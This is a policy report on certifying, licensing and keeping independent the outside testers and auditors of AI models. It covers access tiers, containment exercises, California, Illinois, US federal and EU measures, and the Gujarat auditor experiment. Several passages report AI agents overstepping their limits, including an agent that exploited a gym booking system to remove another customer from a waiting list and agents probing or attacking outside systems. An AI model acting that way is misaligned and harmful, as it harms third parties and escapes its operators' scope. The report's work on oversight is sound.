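These companies had more money and knew more about their own models than almost any external tester will. A small firm that connects a similar agent to similar tools could do as much damage, and the victims wouldn't have agreed to take part. Penetration testers choose each step themselves and can stop at the edge of the agreed scope, whereas an agent being tested picks its own next step, perhaps thousands of times overnight. The task needn't even involve hacking. The Straits Times describes an agent in Australia that was supposed to book a gym class. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed another customer from the waiting list.

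Certification therefore has to cover how testers contain an experiment. They should be able to cut the test environment off from outside networks, use invented targets and accounts, watch the agent as it runs, and stop it at once. They also need to know whom to call if something gets out. Singapore's new guide to testing agents recommends realistic tests that keep potential harm low. It also recommends that testers check which tools an agent used, what data it reached and whether it stayed within its permissions.

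Examiners could test this by giving candidates an environment with a gap that leads to a dummy "outside" system. The candidate has to find the gap before starting the agent. Halfway through, the agent begins to probe a machine outside the scope, and the candidate has to notice, stop the run and report it. This part should be pass or fail on its own. CREST adds up marks across sections, which is acceptable for different kinds of hacking skill, but skill at jailbreaking doesn't make up for letting an agent get into a hospital's network.

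### Security, background and access

Developers want assessors to prove that they can handle sensitive material before they receive any, according to the Frontier Model Forum. What they have to prove should depend on what they'll see. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three levels:

- *Black-box*: testers send a model inputs and see its outputs, with minimal information about how it works.
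- *Grey-box*: they get some further access to the model and substantial information.
- *White-box*: they can examine the model's internal workings and have comprehensive information.

Safeguards complicate this scale, because a tester with only black-box access can do far more harm if the developer has switched off the model's refusals. A jailbreak specialist needs the safeguards on to test them, while someone measuring the most harm the model could do needs them off. A tier should therefore set the most access a tester may receive, and how much of that they get should depend on the purpose of each test.

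For cyber defence, *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes giving models with minimal safeguards to a few organisations, such as makers of major operating systems. They would be chosen for their security, their ability to use the technology well and the great damage an attacker could do by breaching them. Everyone else would get less access. The paper notes that the organisations at the top are valuable targets for hostile states. Top-tier AI testers would be targets too, and a public register of their names would give a foreign intelligence service a list of people to approach.

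Background checks can follow the same principle, with none required for testing public chatbots. Before giving a tester access to an unreleased model, a developer would reasonably want proof of identity and a list of the tester's employers and financial interests. For a model with its safeguards off, the developer might also check for serious convictions. Classified work requires a clearance, which only a government can grant.

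### An illustrative four-tier scheme

The table below is an illustration. No government or company uses it.

| Tier | Skill | Security and background | Safe testing | Most access allowed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open | None required | Accepts published rules | Stays within own account | Public products | Student |
| 2. Certified | Common examination and one field, or an equivalent record of verified findings | Proof of identity, declared interests, secure device | Passes containment exercise | Unreleased models with safeguards on | University laboratory |
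| 3. Trusted | Tier 2 plus good supervised work in the field | Background check, security audit of the organisation | Inspected test environment, named person able to stop a test | Models with safeguards removed, some internal workings | Security firm |
| 4. Cleared | As Tier 3 | Government security clearance, approved site | Isolated site, government supervision | Classified tests | Cleared contractor |

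The student can start the same afternoon. She finds jailbreaks in public chatbots and reports them. After several verified findings, she applies for Tier 2 without taking the field examination. She still has to do the containment exercise, because a record of jailbreaking chatbots doesn't show that she can control an agent.

The university laboratory has three certified biologists and enters at Tier 2. To reach Tier 3 in biology, it would need a secure room, which may cost more than the rest of the process, and rules about who can enter it. Many of its doctoral students may be foreign nationals, and Brundage and colleagues point out that export controls can restrict what foreign nationals may see. The laboratory might therefore have to divide its team.

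The security firm has run penetration tests for years, and its staff know how to stay within an agreed scope and protect a client's secrets. It gets Tier 3 in cyber once its staff have passed the same examinations as everyone else. Its security practices do not qualify it for any tier in biology.

The cleared contractor's staff must meet the Tier 3 skill requirement as well as hold government clearances, because being trusted with secrets doesn't show that someone can break a model. Otherwise, a government may end up sending its most dangerous tests to people whose main qualification is their clearance.

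### Tiers of tester and levels of audit

A tester's tier describes the tester. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale for how thorough a particular piece of work was. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) express how confident an auditor can be in conclusions about a company's safety and security. The costs in the table are the paper's own loose estimates, and the final column gives its forecast from January 2026.

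| Level | Typical length | What auditors can examine | Rough cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with limited internal information | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, internal safety documents, interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
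| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and any system or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value. They might report, for example, that they found no evidence in three weeks that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, they reproduce some of the company's own tests and can catch sloppiness or cherry-picked results, but a determined company could still hide a whole training run. AAL-3 would expose most concealment. AAL-4 is for situations where auditors must assume the company is actively trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues suggest AAL-4 might one day help verify an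 agreement between the United States and China. For now, they recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

An auditor's tier doesn't have to match the AAL of the audit. A Tier 4 contractor could spend three weeks on an AAL-1 audit, and a graduate student could check the statistics in an AAL-3 audit that lasts for years. However, an audit's AAL can affect who is qualified to work on it. Brundage and colleagues expect accredited organisations to lead audits from AAL-2 upwards, and some auditors at AAL-4 may need security clearances. Even an AAL-1 audit typically lets auditors switch off the classifiers that block dangerous inputs and outputs, and the illustrative scheme requires Tier 3 for that access.

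This section has had to number both scales from one to four, but whoever runs the scheme should avoid doing so. A developer could announce that "Level 4 testers" had examined its model, and few readers would realise that the testers had spent only a fortnight on it.

### Whom the tiers would shut out

The people who are best at breaking models don't always have degrees, employers or clean records, so a certification scheme may put off the people it needs. They are already in short supply. NTIA, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, found that the supply of capable evaluators lagged behind AI development, and the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* from DSIT, the British technology ministry, reports skills shortages among companies that check AI systems. ICAEW, a British accountancy body, says that the cost of certification may also disadvantage smaller providers, and that the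 time and expense of certifying cybersecurity products deterred many firms.

Letting people qualify for a tier on their record answers part of this objection. Someone who has reported eight serious, verified jailbreaks has shown their skill better than an exam could. OpenAI already ranks its bounty hunters by loyalty level. But this route favours people with spare time and fields in which outsiders can find flaws in public products. A researcher who studies deception in models may need inside access before she can build a record. A scheme could accept published research or supervised work from her instead.

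Fee waivers are easy to arrange, and Singapore's decision to charge nothing shows that a government can absorb the cost. Waivers help students and freelancers most. Shared facilities would do more for university laboratories, because the examination fee is small compared with the cost of a secure room and the staff to run it. Brundage and colleagues describe auditors working on a developer's premises or on locked-down devices that the developer supplies, and either arrangement would let academics see sensitive models without building their own secure room. Brundage and colleagues also suggest paying and training graduate students and postdoctoral researchers to take part in audits, since universities have many people with the right technical skills.

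The open lowest tier matters only if people can advance from it. It fails if Tier 1 testers send in hundreds of good reports and almost none of those testers reach Tier 2. The body in charge should publish how many people apply for each promotion, how many succeed and how long it takes, with separate figures for academics and independent testers.

Some exclusion is deliberate. A Tier 3 tester can ask a frontier model for help with a weapon and get an answer, so the scheme should turn away even gifted applicants who refuse a background check or can't keep an agent contained. There is much less reason to turn away gifted applicants who only want to test an unreleased model with its safeguards on, so designers can be more lenient with them.

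## What governments have enacted and proposed for overseeing AI testers

Anyone can set up a certification scheme for AI testers, but only a government can ban people from testing AI models without its approval or require developers to hire approved testers. Laws and proposals differ in what the state checks about a tester, what it can revoke after bad work, and whether anyone has to use the tester.

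On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 lets the state designate organisations as experts in assessing AI risk. AB 1405 requires people who audit AI companies' compliance with state law to register. Neither law sets an examination or creates tiers.

### SB 813 and the independent verification organisation

SB 813 creates a type of AI auditor called an independent verification organisation (IVO), which California designates for its demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The law gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application rules, the criteria for designation and the procedure for suspending or removing an IVO, but sets no date for designating the first one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

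Applicants must show that they are competent and describe the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. Letting applicants choose their methods makes sense because building evaluations that measure what they are meant to is "notoriously difficult", according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). But it will make IVOs hard to compare, since one might attack a model for three weeks while another runs a fixed set of questions.

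The agency must also consider whether an applicant employs people with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results. This rule is clearly meant to stop developers from paying extra for favorable results, but its wording also seems to rule out assessments on bug-bounty terms, in which the developer pays for each jailbreak found. An IVO could presumably still enter a public bounty as separate work.

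The grounds for suspension include misleading statements in an application or audit report, poor record-keeping, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity. Losing the designation would embarrass an organisation but wouldn't stop it from testing models, because testers don't have to be IVOs. Developers don't have to hire IVOs either. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework".

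A developer might hire an IVO anyway, to reassure customers or prepare for a lawsuit. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, a court can consider that an audit followed a standard identified under SB 813, but the audit doesn't settle the case.

Each IVO must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes to its governance or funding. The report need not include the IVO's findings, so an IVO could discover a serious flaw in a frontier model and comply with SB 813 without telling the state.

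### AB 1405 and the register of auditors

AB 1405 has more force than the scheme for independent verification organisations (IVOs), under which an organisation that loses its IVO status loses only a title. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must open a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, so an auditor removed from the register can no longer do that work.

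Registering is easy by comparison. Auditors give their contact details, the California laws they audit against, any certifications they hold and a description of their services of up to 500 words. They also submit their standard procedure and explain the basis for any claim that it is accurate. The agency publishes all this with a notice that registration isn't an endorsement, but auditors must also print their registration number on their advertising.

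Most of the law's requirements concern the work itself. An audit team must collectively have the necessary skills. Its report must describe the report's limitations, including anything in scope that the team didn't assess and any important gaps in its access. Britain's CHECK scheme has a similar rule for penetration testers. Auditors must keep their supporting documents for ten years.

Auditors can't review their own work. They also can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a role at the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking a job there only while they are taking part in the audit, so they could start negotiating as soon as their work on it ends.

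Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website. The agency may then investigate, remove the auditor and refer the case to the attorney general, but it must first give the auditor written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. Licensed accountants can satisfy the rules on reports and independence by following their own professional standards, and the state accountancy board handles complaints about them. An accountancy licence is good evidence that someone can keep records and recognise a conflict of interest, but hardly any evidence that they can find ways to make a language model fail.

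### Which red-teaming is a covered audit

The register covers only audits of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that an AI model's owner needs in order to comply with state law, which excludes much red-teaming. The table gives an interpretation of how the definition applies to some typical jobs. The agency can adopt regulations that settle the doubtful cases.

| Work | Covered? | Reason |
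|---|---|---|
| Ines, the hypothetical chemist, reports a jailbreak to a chatbot's bug bounty | Almost certainly not | She is testing the chatbot's answers, not the company's compliance |
| A laboratory measures what a model knows about nerve agents | No | A model's ability is not a control |
| A security firm attacks a model's safeguards so that the developer can improve them | Probably not | The safeguards may be a system the law requires, but the firm isn't assessing compliance |
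| The same firm attacks the same safeguards to check that they meet the developer's published commitments | Probably | State law makes large developers follow their published safety frameworks |
| A reviewer checks whether a developer carried out the risk assessments its framework promises | Yes | This is a direct check of a process the law requires |

The security firm might use the same staff and attacks in both jobs but need to register for only one. A developer wanting to use an unregistered firm could describe the work as research. Many of the best red-teamers will therefore have no reason to register, so the register will be a poor guide to who is good at red-teaming. Registration also does not protect a tester from laws against unauthorised access to computers.

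The ban applies to any person who conducts a covered audit, but the law defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party. Read literally, the law might require a developer's own compliance staff to have a registration they couldn't get, which legislators presumably didn't intend.

### Why California regulated auditors before requiring audits

An early version of SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Versions of state bills on companion chatbots and health-care AI also included audit requirements. None of these requirements had become law by July 2026, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

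Industry groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, had objected that audits were only as good as the auditors. They wanted auditors to hold certified credentials, have a duty of confidentiality and face consequences for misconduct, and they described the supply of AI auditors as "virtually non-existent". The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who could audit and to what standard.

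The objection is reasonable, but heeding it could mean never starting. Few people will train as AI auditors until someone has to hire them, and legislators won't require that until auditors exist. The two laws create the auditors' roles first and leave hiring requirements for later. MLex (2026) quotes Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, who expects audit requirements to follow and predicts that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit".

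In June 2026, SB 813 came close to creating grades. The bill provided for ordinary auditors, who would check minimum legal compliance, and IVOs, which the committee called "super-auditors", to check whether a system went well beyond that minimum. A new seven-member commission would have written both sets of standards. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to do this for medicine, finance, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. The final law drops the commission and the two-level standard, and requires the agency to hold working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. GovBuddy's summary of the law still describes a commission, so the text of the law is a more reliable source.

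### The plan to make independent testing compulsory in California

The demand may come sooner than lawmakers expected. After AI agents attacked outside organisations in 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up work on both laws and asked four experts to recommend more, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The experts included Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who works on legal systems for AI, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. The Government Operations Agency consulted them and published the resulting report in November.

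It recommends that the state set baseline standards for AI companies, which would then have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. IVOs would need a licence. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, they would turn the state's standards into test procedures, get enough access to models to assess them continuously, and give regulators their unredacted findings. That last duty would fill the gap in SB 813's annual reports.

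The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or technical expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The report also recommends that California consider having officials assign auditors to developers, and that it extend whistleblower protection to contractors. Many external testers are contractors, and they may see things inside a company that its employees are afraid to report.

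Under the same plan, officials could order a developer to shut down a model at once if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The developer could challenge the order in court. If the evidence came from an IVO, the judge would want to know how the testers got their result, whether anyone could repeat it and why they were competent to interpret it. A finding that can take a widely used product offline needs stronger support than one that a developer adds to a list of fixes.

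None of this is binding. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December 2026. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly, but the commitment CalMatters quotes covers incident reporting and shutdown powers, not licensing testers. If California requires continuous testing, it will have to license enough IVOs to do it, or it will repeat the delays that drove some US agencies to use unauthorised cloud services.

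### Compulsory audits in Illinois and Congress

In 2026, the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which requires large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. By July, Governor JB Pritzker had signalled that he would sign it, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

Illinois relies mainly on disclosure to keep auditors honest. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill requires the audit report to name the people who did the work and set out their methods, the information they reviewed and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can see the full report, and the developer publishes a summary. The developer chooses the auditor, who must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices".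 AI auditors haven't had generations to agree on such standards, as accountants have, so the phrase leaves much to the individual auditor.

The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own published safety framework. A developer could pass by fully following a weak framework, and an auditor could check this without attempting any jailbreaks.

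The Great American AI Act would go further. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a discussion draft in June 2026 to gather comments before introducing a bill. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, and suspend or revoke the licenses of IVOs that broke the rules. Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year and give it unredacted documents and access to staff. The IVO would check compliance, as in Illinois, but also judge whether the developer's safety framework was adequate.

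This is the fullest set of powers over testers in any of the American texts, and it would need a capable licensing body. CAISSI, the existing federal centre, has a small budget and reportedly no permanent director. It would have to set qualifications for IVOs, read their audits of every large developer twice a year and investigate complaints, which is different work from the evaluations it does now. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes giving accreditation and funding to a new clearinghouse instead.

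Some of the pressure for a federal licence comes from Anthropic, an AI developer. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June 2026 that the government should regulate frontier models much as it regulates aircraft, and block releases that fail safety tests. He wants qualified third parties to test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the others. In an accompanying proposal, Anthropic says the government should explore licensing evaluators. The proposal would also let evaluators publish their concerns about a developer, including how it treated them during the review, as long as they didn't reveal its confidential information.

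### Voluntary agreements and the White House accord

For now, federal oversight depends on companies' consent. The first testing agreements, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, gave CAISI's predecessor access to major new models before and after release. The agreements don't license private testers, and a developer can decline to renew its agreement.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, outside audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI.

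At a meeting on 3 December, officials and the companies agreed that each company would form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, and by then each company will "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before settling the standards those auditors will check. An auditor that helped write the standards would be judging its own work, which California's AB 1405 prohibits.

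Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. According to ITPro, OpenAI says its programme also supports its commitments under the accord. Depending on the evaluation, assessors can use OpenAI's monitoring systems and model checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training).

The four groups of assessors have limited access to OpenAI's employees. Apollo Research, one of the four, can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else gets in touch, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors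 can ask to speak to more people and that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations.

An outsider who reads everyone's messages could expose a great deal that has nothing to do with safety, and OpenAI has broken no standard because none exists. But the lack of a standard is the weakness of a pledge, which leaves OpenAI facing at most public criticism, such as complaints to NPR. A licensing law could define "employee-like access" and penalise a company that fell short of it.

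### Europe and Britain

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, which is similar to what AI developers call red-teaming. The act doesn't require outsiders to do this testing. The EU's code of practice for these developers, published in July 2025, goes further. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the act.

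Under the code's safety and security chapter, signatories bring in qualified independent evaluators to test a model alongside their own staff. Evaluators qualify if they know the relevant risk, have technical skill and experience in evaluating models, keep information secure and agree to protect commercial secrets. The developer decides whether an evaluator meets these requirements.

A developer can skip external evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator after searching early, for example by advertising for 20 business days. The second exception accounts for the shortage of evaluators, but it also gives developers a reason to be too selective. A public list of qualified evaluators would make it much easier to check a developer's claim that it couldn't find one. The European Commission can also appoint independent experts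 to evaluate a model on its behalf, so it doesn't have to rely entirely on the developer's choice of evaluator.

Britain is trying to build the profession before regulating it. In its 2025 roadmap, the technology ministry considered certifying or registering individual practitioners, certifying their methods and accrediting the companies that employ them. It was wary of accrediting companies while the field lacked settled standards, so its consortium is starting with ethics and skills. None of this requires developers to hire testers. Britain has put more thought than California into what individual testers should know, but has made less progress on how to deal with bad ones.

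### Competing private regulators

In most of these schemes, a government writes the standard and a private organisation checks compliance. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that private bodies should do both. A government would license and supervise several of these bodies. Each would write its own safety standards, and developers could choose one body or none. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that its customers caused by misusing its models.

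A private body is attractive because it can rewrite its tests in weeks when a new kind of attack appears, and it can pay enough to hire people who understand frontier models. The protection from lawsuits gives developers a reason to join, which was missing from the industry consortium that RAND's researchers considered.

SB 813 originally resembled this proposal closely. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version had the attorney general designate private bodies for renewable three-year terms. These bodies would certify AI models and withdraw the certificate from any model that stopped meeting their requirements. In lawsuits over injury or property damage, courts would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the other side showed otherwise. The enacted law includes neither the certificates for models nor the presumption.

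The main worry is a race to the bottom. If every certificate gives the same protection, developers will prefer the body with the weakest requirements, and strict bodies will lose customers until they loosen their standards. Ball answers that the government can revoke a lax body's licence, and the developers it certified then lose their protection, so developers would have a reason to avoid a body that looked too lax.

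Whether that works depends on how likely revocation is. Suppose the protection is worth $40 million a year to a developer, and that a strict body's demands cost it $10 million a year and a lenient body's $2 million. Choosing the lenient body saves $8 million. If the government has a probability q of revoking that body's licence in a given year, which would cost the developer a year's protection, the expected loss is q × $40 million. The strict body is the better choice only if

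q × 40 > 8, so q > 0.2

The government would have to close more than one lenient body in five each year, even if it never made a mistake about a strict one. Doubling the value of the protection would halve the threshold to one in ten, but would prevent people who were harmed from winning damages. The threat of closure would matter most, but also be weakest, if one body certified nearly every large developer. Revoking that body's licence would expose the whole industry to lawsuits on the same day, so a government might well decide to ignore the body's leniency.

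The same problem can arise without any protection from lawsuits. A developer that must hire a licensed red team, but can choose which one, may prefer the team that finds the fewest flaws. A regulator could check for this by having a second team retest a sample of models and comparing the two teams' findings.

### The measures compared

| Measure | Status | What the state checks | What it can withdraw | Must a developer use the tester? |
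|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law, rules due by January 2028 | An organisation's expertise, methods and independence | IVO designation | No |
| California AB 1405 | Law, register due by January 2029 | Information the auditor supplies, then its conduct | Registration, and with it the right to do covered audits | No, but anyone who does a covered audit must register |
| California report of November 2026 | Recommendation | Expertise and independence | Licence | Yes |
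| Illinois SB 315 | Passed by the legislature, audits from 2028 | The audit report | No auditor's licence, as the bill relies on disclosure | Yes, every year |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Qualifications, conflicts of interest and conduct | Licence | Yes, twice a year |
| CAISSI's agreements | In operation | Nothing about private testers, as government staff lead the tests | Nothing | No |
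| White House accord | Signed, auditors due by 31 December 2026 | Nothing binding | Nothing | Only by voluntary promise |
| EU code of practice | In operation for signatories | Whether the developer kept its commitments | Nothing from the evaluator | Signatories must, with two exceptions |
| UK plans | In development | Nothing yet | Nothing yet | No |
| Ball's private governance | Academic proposal | The private body's standards and supervision | The body's licence, and its developers' protection from lawsuits | No, but protection from lawsuits depends on it |

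## Keeping certified testers independent of the companies they test

Certification screens out incompetent testers, but competent testers may still go easy on a developer because they want it to hire them again.

### How a good tester becomes a lenient one

Suppose Ines, the hypothetical chemist, now runs a small laboratory whose staff hold every certificate available. A developer can choose among three qualified outside laboratories, including hers, to test its next model. One of the others wrote a harsh report last year, so the developer hires Ines instead. Her fee is $500,000, about half her laboratory's income. California's SB 813 bars fees that depend on the result, but hers is the same whatever she finds, so that ban doesn't cover it.

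The developer also decides what Ines may see. It gives her three weeks with a nearly finished model but withholds the results of its own chemistry tests. She finds that the model sometimes corrects mistakes in a recipe for a poison. She could fairly call this "significant help" or "limited help", and the developer's staff, who have been pleasant to work with, prefer "limited". Another model is due in the spring and she has salaries to pay, so she writes "limited".

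A chemist who tests AI models may become cautious about what she reports if she needs the company to give her access again, even if nobody has bribed her or asked her to lie and her chemistry is still good. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind both of the state's new auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

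Testers can have ties to AI companies besides the fees they receive. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that many skilled testers used to work for AI companies and may still own shares they can't yet sell. Others may hope for a job at a company they are assessing. A certification body can deal with some of these conflicts itself by banning such shareholdings or limiting how much of a testing laboratory's income comes from one developer. But a 25% limit would require every laboratory to have at least four clients, and there are only a handful of frontier developers.

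Even when testers are under no pressure, a developer can also get a flattering result by commissioning several tests and publishing only the mildest report. Suppose a model has ten serious flaws and three equally good laboratories test it separately, each with a 60% chance of finding any given flaw. On average, each finds six. The mildest of the three reports would list about 4.7 flaws on average, while all three together would list about 9.4. Requiring developers to announce every outside test before it starts would make it harder to withhold the other two reports.

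### Where the bond-rating comparison fits

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits could repeat the mistakes of the bond rating business. Rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay, and the seller of the bond often pays for the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, sellers could effectively shop for the rating they wanted.

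*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies of how business interests affect credit ratings. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal monitoring team judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

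AI developers likewise choose and often pay the people who judge them, and the public relies on the result. But red-team reports have no standard grade, which makes it hard for a developer to compare testers' offers before hiring one, and for outsiders to spot a lenient report. Rating agencies also grade many bonds, and some borrowers eventually default, which shows whether the grades were accurate. But a tester who reports that a model can't help with a biological weapon may never learn whether that was right.

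Several leading AI testers are non-profits funded by donations, so a developer has less financial influence over them than a bond issuer has over a rating agency. But the developer can still deny them access to its models. Paying testers from an independent fund would therefore solve less of the problem in AI than in bond ratings.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from pollution control in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the factory's air and water, and reports to the state regulator.

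The auditors worked in certified teams of four, which needed degrees in relevant subjects and had to renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify a firm for false reports. But factories paid about $480 on average for an audit, and a proper one cost about $800 at a typical textile factory, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

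Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, in 2009 and 2010. For those factories:

- The researchers assigned the auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
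- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to factories under the old system, whose auditors didn't expect it. The readings for particulate air pollution show how the auditors had been cheating.

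| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings that fell just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings that fell in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the particulate limit, but back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

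Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories where the researchers had assigned them. The improvement was large, and it came from giving already qualified auditors better incentives rather than from replacing bad auditors with good ones. This result also counts against the view, which Duflo and colleagues attribute to Bazerman and others, that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests can't be impartial.

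Factories under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations six months after the last audits. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This makes sense because the regulator punished extreme violations far more often. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

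Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300, though they call these figures tentative.

### What Gujarat cannot show about AI

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an AI scheme could get most of the benefit from back-checks alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without random assignment, for example, an auditor who wants more work would still gain from a reputation for leniency. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus helped by itself, but the researchers didn't assign it at random. They also followed the factories for only about two years, and the back-checkers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

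Back-checks would be harder to interpret in AI. If a second laboratory repeats a measurement at the same chimney ten days later and gets double the result, there is reason to doubt the first laboratory's work. But a red team that misses a jailbreak found by a second team may only have been unlucky. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative much beyond the settings tested. Paying red-teamers for matching each other's results could also discourage them from trying unusual attacks.

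Duflo and colleagues mention another way to check an auditor, from a theoretical paper by Rahman. Whoever employs the auditor changes something at random and sees whether the auditor reports the change. For AI, the body overseeing the test could have a weakness planted in the copy of the model that testers receive. If the testers don't report it, they are either not skilled enough to find it or not candid enough to report it. However, the developer would probably have to plant the weakness, and it could tip off a tester it liked.

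Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms and a regulator that could close factories. Randomly assigning testers does little to keep them independent when only two organisations are qualified to test for deception. And if nobody can penalise a developer for a bad result, honest reports may not change its behaviour.

### A small sector with few sources of money

METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026). In August 2026, METR said donors had committed about $71 million over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds benchmarks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced $40 million in new funding. The Decoder reports that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which campaigns for independent audits, raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies.

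These are large sums for non-profits and start-ups, but small compared with the tens of billions of dollars that leading developers have raised. They also don't buy much. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one tester said his team would have to buy information about unpublished software flaws to do some of its cyber testing responsibly. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the other bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments.

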